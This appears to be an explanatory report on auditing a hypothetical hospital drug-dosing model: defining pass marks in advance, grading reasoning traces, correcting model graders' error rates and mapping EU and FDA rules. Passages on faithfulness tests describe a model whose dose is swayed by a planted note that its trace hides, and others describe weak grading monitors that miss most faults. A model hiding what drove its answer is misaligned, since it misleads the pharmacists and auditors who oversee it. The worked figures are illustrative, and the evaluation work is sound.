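An audit can support a decision to deploy a system only if a bad result would have stopped the deployment. The auditor has to write down the intended use, the definition of an error and the pass mark before grading begins, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards. Althoubi recorded 16 numerical predictions before running the analyses to test them. Five were wrong, and three of those led him to rewrite or withdraw a claim.

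Suppose a children's hospital wants a model to propose drug doses for a pharmacist to approve. For each case, the system samples 15 reasoning traces, returns the majority dose and shows the pharmacist one of the traces that led to it.

### Stating the claim and drawing the cases

The hospital's claim has to be specific enough for an audit to refute. "The model reasons well about doses" is too vague. The hospital should specify the system's version number, the wards, the types of medicine and the pharmacist's role. It should then claim that the system gives the right dose in at least 95% of cases and that no more than 10% of those right doses come with faulty reasoning. Errors that could seriously injure a child need a separate, much lower limit.

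The version number matters because an update can change both the answers and the traces. Agha and colleagues fixed the model versions on one date for their planned study of clinical reasoning and will document any later change.

How people will use the trace determines how much its faults matter. If pharmacists see only the dose, a faulty trace is mainly a warning about future cases. If they copy the child's weight from the trace, the fault can reach a patient even though the dose was right. If the hospital plans to read traces to find out what influenced the model, it needs evidence that the traces are faithful as well as sound.

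The auditor should draw cases at random from real ward requests, over a period long enough to include weekends and unusual prescriptions. One way is to run the system alongside current practice without anyone acting on its answers. This keeps the abbreviations and mistakes in real notes, which also gives the model fewer cues that it is being tested. Two pharmacists then agree on the right dose for each case without seeing the system's answer. In this example, the hospital collects 2,500 cases and the system is right on 2,400, or 96%.

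A random sample will contain few of the most dangerous cases. The hospital therefore draws a second sample of 300 cases, all involving newborns or drugs with a narrow safe range, and reports its results separately. Pooling the two samples without reweighting them would give dangerous cases far more weight than their share of ward work.

### Defining an error and choosing the traces

In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues asked labellers to identify the first false step, not the step most responsible for the answer. Judging responsibility would have required a second, less reliable decision. A hospital has to make that decision because it needs to know which errors could hurt someone, but it can do so in a separate stage. Graders first mark false steps and any missing required step, such as a unit conversion. Pharmacists then read each flagged trace in full and judge whether the answer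 depends on the error and how much harm the error could do.

They should judge severity by what the error could do in another case, where no maximum dose may hide it.

A small pilot shows which distinctions people can make. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a field for the type of error after annotators put about three quarters of their judgements into two categories. If pharmacists can't agree on seven levels of severity, the hospital should use fewer.

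When the system picks its answer by a vote across several traces, the auditor also has to choose which traces to grade. If pharmacists see a trace, the audit should cover the traces they see, because those are the ones that can mislead them. The software may choose which trace to display by a rule, such as highest confidence, so the displayed traces may be better or worse than the rest.

If the system displays only the dose, the auditor can draw one trace at random from the winning votes in each case to estimate how often an accepted answer comes from faulty reasoning. Drawing from a single pool of all winning votes would give easy cases too much weight, because a case won 15 to 0 would add 15 traces to the pool and a case won 8 to 7 would add only 8.

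The hospital in the example shows a trace, so its auditor randomly picks 200 of the 2,400 cases with correct doses and takes the displayed trace from each.

### Grading the traces and testing faithfulness

The graders see the case and the trace but not the agreed dose, because knowing that an answer is right makes them more likely to pass faulty reasoning. If they received only the 200 traces with correct doses, they could still guess that every answer was right. The auditor therefore adds the traces from the 100 cases with wrong doses and puts all 300 in random order.

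The hospital also needs to decide in advance how good a model grader must be. Besides a kappa of at least 0.60, Agha and colleagues require the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree, to be above 0.75. Ordinary correlation doesn't count towards the decision, because a grader that gave every trace one point too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts.

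Faithfulness needs its own experiment because grading can't reveal it. The auditor might take 100 further cases and add a colleague's note suggesting a particular wrong dose. A second run would use a neutral note of similar length, to show how often the model gives that wrong dose anyway. Suppose 14 answers switch to the wrong dose with the misleading note and two with the neutral one. The suggestion then probably caused about 12 of the 14 switches. If ten of the 14 traces never mention the note, pharmacists reading them would usually not see what had changed the dose.

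This result should stay separate from the share of faulty traces because the two problems have different remedies. For example, the hospital could remove colleagues' suggestions from the model's input, but that wouldn't teach the model to convert units. The hospital also has little clinical work to copy. In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that removed evidence to see whether a model's answer changed, and it used multiple-choice questions.

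### Correcting the flag rate for grader error

Suppose the graders flag 30 of the 200 traces with right answers, or 15%. The 95% interval runs from about 11% to 21%. It accounts for chance in the selection of traces but not for the graders' mistakes.

Graders flag some faulty traces correctly and some sound ones wrongly. If r is the true share of faulty traces,

flag rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

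Solving for r gives

r = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. The formula is the 1978 Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

If the graders have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the estimate is (0.15 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or about 7%. That is about 14 faulty traces out of 200. The graders would correctly flag about 11 of these and wrongly flag about 19 of the 186 sound traces, so nearly two thirds of the 30 observed flags are false alarms.

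The sensitivity and specificity are estimated from traces that experts have labelled, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that accounts for this uncertainty. They call a correct response "positive", so their sensitivity is the specificity used here. If the hospital measured its graders on 100 faulty and 100 sound traces, the interval for the true rate runs from zero to about 17%.

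Most of the uncertainty about the graders comes from their specificity, because sound traces are so common that a small change in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the number of flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, perhaps ten sound and ten faulty traces, then dividing the remaining labels between the two kinds in the way that narrows the interval most. Here, labelling 170 sound traces and 30 faulty ones would narrow the interval by about a tenth without labelling more traces in total.

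Finding even 30 natural errors is laborious, though. If 7% of the traces that reach right answers are faulty, experts would have to read about 420 such traces. The auditor could plant errors instead, but Yeadon and colleagues warn that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make. A grader's sensitivity to planted errors could therefore be a misleading guide to its sensitivity to natural ones.

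Experts could instead read all 30 flagged traces and a random half of the 170 that passed. If they find 11 faulty traces among the flagged ones and one among the other 85, the estimate is (11 + 2) / 200, or 6.5%. The faulty trace among the 85 counts twice because each trace in that half also represents one that nobody read. This method takes 115 expert readings and doesn't rely on grader error rates measured on another set of traces, but one more faulty trace among the 85 would raise the estimate by a percentage point.

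### Why weak graders make the estimate unstable

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J, a measure of grader quality. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. The table shows how the estimate changes if the graders flag four fewer or four more traces.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Youden's J | 26 of 200 flagged | 30 of 200 flagged | 34 of 200 flagged |
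|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.98 | 0.93 | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.70 | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.50 | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.30 and 0.90 | 0.20 | 15% | 25% | 35% |

Small errors in the specificity can distort the estimate just as much. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and 30 flags, the estimate is 13% if the specificity is 0.95 and zero if it is 0.85.

With the error rates of real graders, the correction can produce an impossible result. Using the rates that Yeadon and colleagues report for answer-blind grading, an auditor would correct a 15% flag rate to 16% if the grader were Claude Fable 5 and to −5% if it were Grok 4.3. A negative estimate means that the grader raised fewer flags than expected from false alarms alone. This can happen by chance, or because the grader's specificity on these traces differs from the published figure. Reporting the estimate as 0% hides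 the problem.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J alongside any corrected estimate and warns against assuming that a grader is equally good at judging different models. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. In a case like this, using the same grader error rates to correct both models' scores can make the less accurate model appear better. In one of Fiedler's simulations, correcting with shared error rates was worse than using the raw scores. The hospital should therefore measure its graders again whenever it changes the dosing model.

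A grader's accuracy can also vary across cases from the same model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that the correction will be wrong if graders make more mistakes on high-risk items than on the set used to test them. Long notes about newborns, for example, could be harder to grade and more dangerous to get wrong. The hospital would need expert labels for such notes before correcting its results.

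A very low flag rate isn't reassuring if the grader misses most faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied graders of AI agents that carry out transactions and found a sensitivity of roughly 0.2. In one set of conversations, the grader flagged nothing. The formula can't correct for missed faults in that case, because with no flags and no false alarms it gives a fault rate of zero at any sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 0.2, no flags in 300 independent traces would still be compatible with faults in about 5% of them.

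### Intervals for related traces

Two traces for the same question provide less evidence than traces for two different questions. They share wording, difficulty and possible traps, so if the model misreads a weight given in pounds in one trace, it may well do so in the other. An interval calculated as if the traces were independent will be too narrow.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole questions. The software draws as many questions as the audit contained, at random and with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the traces for each drawn question, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those results forms the interval. Yeadon and colleagues did this 2,000 times for 79 questions with three traces each. Althoubi also resampled whole problems, keeping the eight samples for each one together.

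Suppose the hospital's 200 traces had come from only 50 cases, with four traces each. If the correlation between the verdicts on two traces from one case were 0.5, the 200 traces would be worth about 80 independent ones:

200 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5) = 80

The interval for the 15% flag rate would then run from about 9% to 24%, compared with 11% to 21% for 200 separate cases. Taking one trace per case avoids most of the problem. If some children appear in the sample several times, the auditor should resample children instead of cases.

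The bootstrap can also include uncertainty about the graders. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. They resampled the 82 reviewed papers 10,000 times. Each time, they redrew the model's sensitivity and specificity from the range of values consistent with its test results, then applied the correction formula. The method still assumes that the model's error rates are constant across all pairs.

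### What zero failures can show

Suppose pharmacists read all 300 traces from the high-risk sample and find no critical failures. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The audit can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of the limit. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. The cases must be independent. If the 300 traces came from 100 cases whose traces always fail or pass together, the limit would be about 3%.

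The calculation also assumes that the readers catch every failure. If the hospital's readers had a sensitivity of 0.8 and flagged nothing, the limit would rise from 1% to about 1.25%.

### What to report beside accuracy

In the example, experts also read the traces behind all 100 wrong doses and find 92 unsound and 8 sound. These counts and the corrected estimate for right answers fill in the four-way table.

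| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right dose** | About 2,229 cases (89%) | About 171 cases (7%) |
| **Wrong dose** | 8 cases (0.3%) | 92 cases (4%) |

The top row is much less certain than the bottom one. The interval for faulty reasoning behind correct doses runs from zero to 17%, so the 171 could be anything up to about 420.

The remaining results need their own lines, with the uncertainty beside each one.

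| Measure | Result | Uncertainty or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Right doses | 96% of 2,500 | 95.2% to 96.7% |
| Flagged traces with right doses | 15% of 200 | 11% to 21% |
| Faulty traces after correction | 7% | 0% to 17% |
| Errors confirmed among the 30 flags | 8 minor, 3 moderate, none critical | Excludes errors the graders missed |
| Critical failures in high-risk cases | None in 300 | Up to about 1% |
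| Agreement between two pharmacists on errors | Kappa of 0.70 | Measured on 60 traces |
| Answers switched by a misleading note | 14 of 100, against 2 with a neutral note | 10 of the 14 traces omitted the note |

Combining these results into one score would discard information the hospital needs. Suppose a score averages the percentages for accuracy, soundness and faithfulness. One system gets 96, 93 and 60, and another gets 80, 79 and 90. Both average 83, but the second gives five times as many wrong doses. The first might suit a hospital where pharmacists check every dose and nobody relies on the trace to explain what influenced the dose. That system would be a poor choice for a hospital that relies on traces to detect hidden influences. Changing the weights can't resolve this, because the two hospitals need different things.

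A combined score also lets good results offset a dangerous one, which is why clinical rubrics need safety caps. The equivalent in a deployment audit is a separate limit on critical errors that applies regardless of other results.

### Letting severity set the pass mark

The hospital claimed that faulty reasoning lay behind at most 10% of correct doses. The audit's estimate is 7%, but the interval extends to 17%, so the audit hasn't established the claim. Comparing the upper end of the interval with the limit means the system passes only if there is strong evidence that it meets the limit. This is sensible where errors can injure people, though for minor errors a hospital might reasonably accept an estimate below the limit.

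Grading more traces would narrow the interval. If the true rate is about 7%, bringing the upper end below 10% with the current graders would take roughly 2,000 graded traces and another 2,000 that experts had confirmed as sound. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, about 520 of each would be enough. Experts who read about 310 random traces themselves would achieve the same precision without a model grader. A model grader saves labour mainly when the hospital can reuse the same calibration, such as for monitoring one system every month, and that requires the grader's error rates to stay stable.

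The hospital can set the pass mark for critical errors by working backwards from the harm it is prepared to accept. Suppose it handles 20,000 doses a year and decides that a critical error should reach a child no more than once in two years. If pharmacists catch 90% of such errors, the system can make at most five a year, or one in 4,000 doses. To show that it meets this limit, the system would have to complete about 12,000 cases without a critical error.

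A separate dose calculator could make the target more realistic. If it blocked 95% of critical errors before they reached the pharmacist, the system could make 100 critical errors a year, or one in 200 doses, and about 600 clean cases would be enough to test that limit. The hospital's 300 high-risk cases would still be too few. This calculation assumes that the calculator and the pharmacist miss different errors. If both rely on the same wrong weight in the child's notes, they will often miss the same errors, and a limit of one in 200 would be too loose.

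The hospital should therefore not approve the claim as written. It could test more high-risk cases, or exclude newborns and narrow-range drugs from the first release. It could also stop displaying the trace, which would prevent pharmacists from copying a wrong weight from it but would remove any help it gives them in catching wrong doses. A trial with pharmacists could compare the two effects. Any change of model or prompt would require a new audit, because the old results came from a different system.

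### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements considered here, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A dosing system that counts as a medical device would probably fall under Annex I. The regulation also allows the European Commission to limit some duties where product law gives equivalent protection. In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed changes to medical-device law and to the Annex I list, so the rules for medical systems may change further.

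The Act's section on *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* covers each of the main subjects of an audit, as the table shows.

| Subject | What the Act will require | What it does not explicitly require |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Evidence that right answers come from sound reasoning |
| Logging | Automatic records of events relevant to risk and monitoring | Storage of reasoning traces |
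| Explanation | Enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Evidence that an explanation reflects the process behind the output |
| Human oversight | People who can interpret, override or stop the system and who know the danger of relying on it too much | Evidence that reading traces helps them catch errors |

The Act doesn't set a pass mark for accuracy. It leaves the provider to choose "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The test data must reflect the setting where people will use the system, which supports drawing cases from real wards. Providers must keep automatic logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. A hospital that wants to be able to investigate a faulty trace a year later would have to arrange longer storage itself.

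The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation. *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, as worded on RGPD, lets a person ask what role an AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers most uses in Annex III, so it wouldn't apply to a dosing system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The article's original start date was 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it probably has little effect before then. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC argues for a broader reading, in which explanations include how the system used a person's information to reach the outcome. That reading comes closer to requiring faithfulness, but it is a proposed interpretation rather than a settled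 rule.

Technical standards could eventually supply more detail. A system that meets the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Medical devices also have an established international standard on risk management, ISO 14971, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk. This fits a pass mark based on severity, but the standard has no specific test for a language model's reasoning.

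In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from that category. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A sound but unfaithful trace might help them do this, and the condition doesn't require proof that the displayed basis produced the recommendation. For AI software that does count as a device, the FDA's nonbinding draft guidance of January 2025 recommended evidence about performance, information for users and plans for monitoring after release.

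None of these rules explicitly requires evidence that a model's written reasoning is sound or faithful, but an audit could still help a provider meet them. The EU Act requires the instructions for use to be correct and to describe any features that help explain the output. A provider that presented reasoning traces as explanations would be claiming that they are faithful, and perturbation tests could show whether that claim was accurate.
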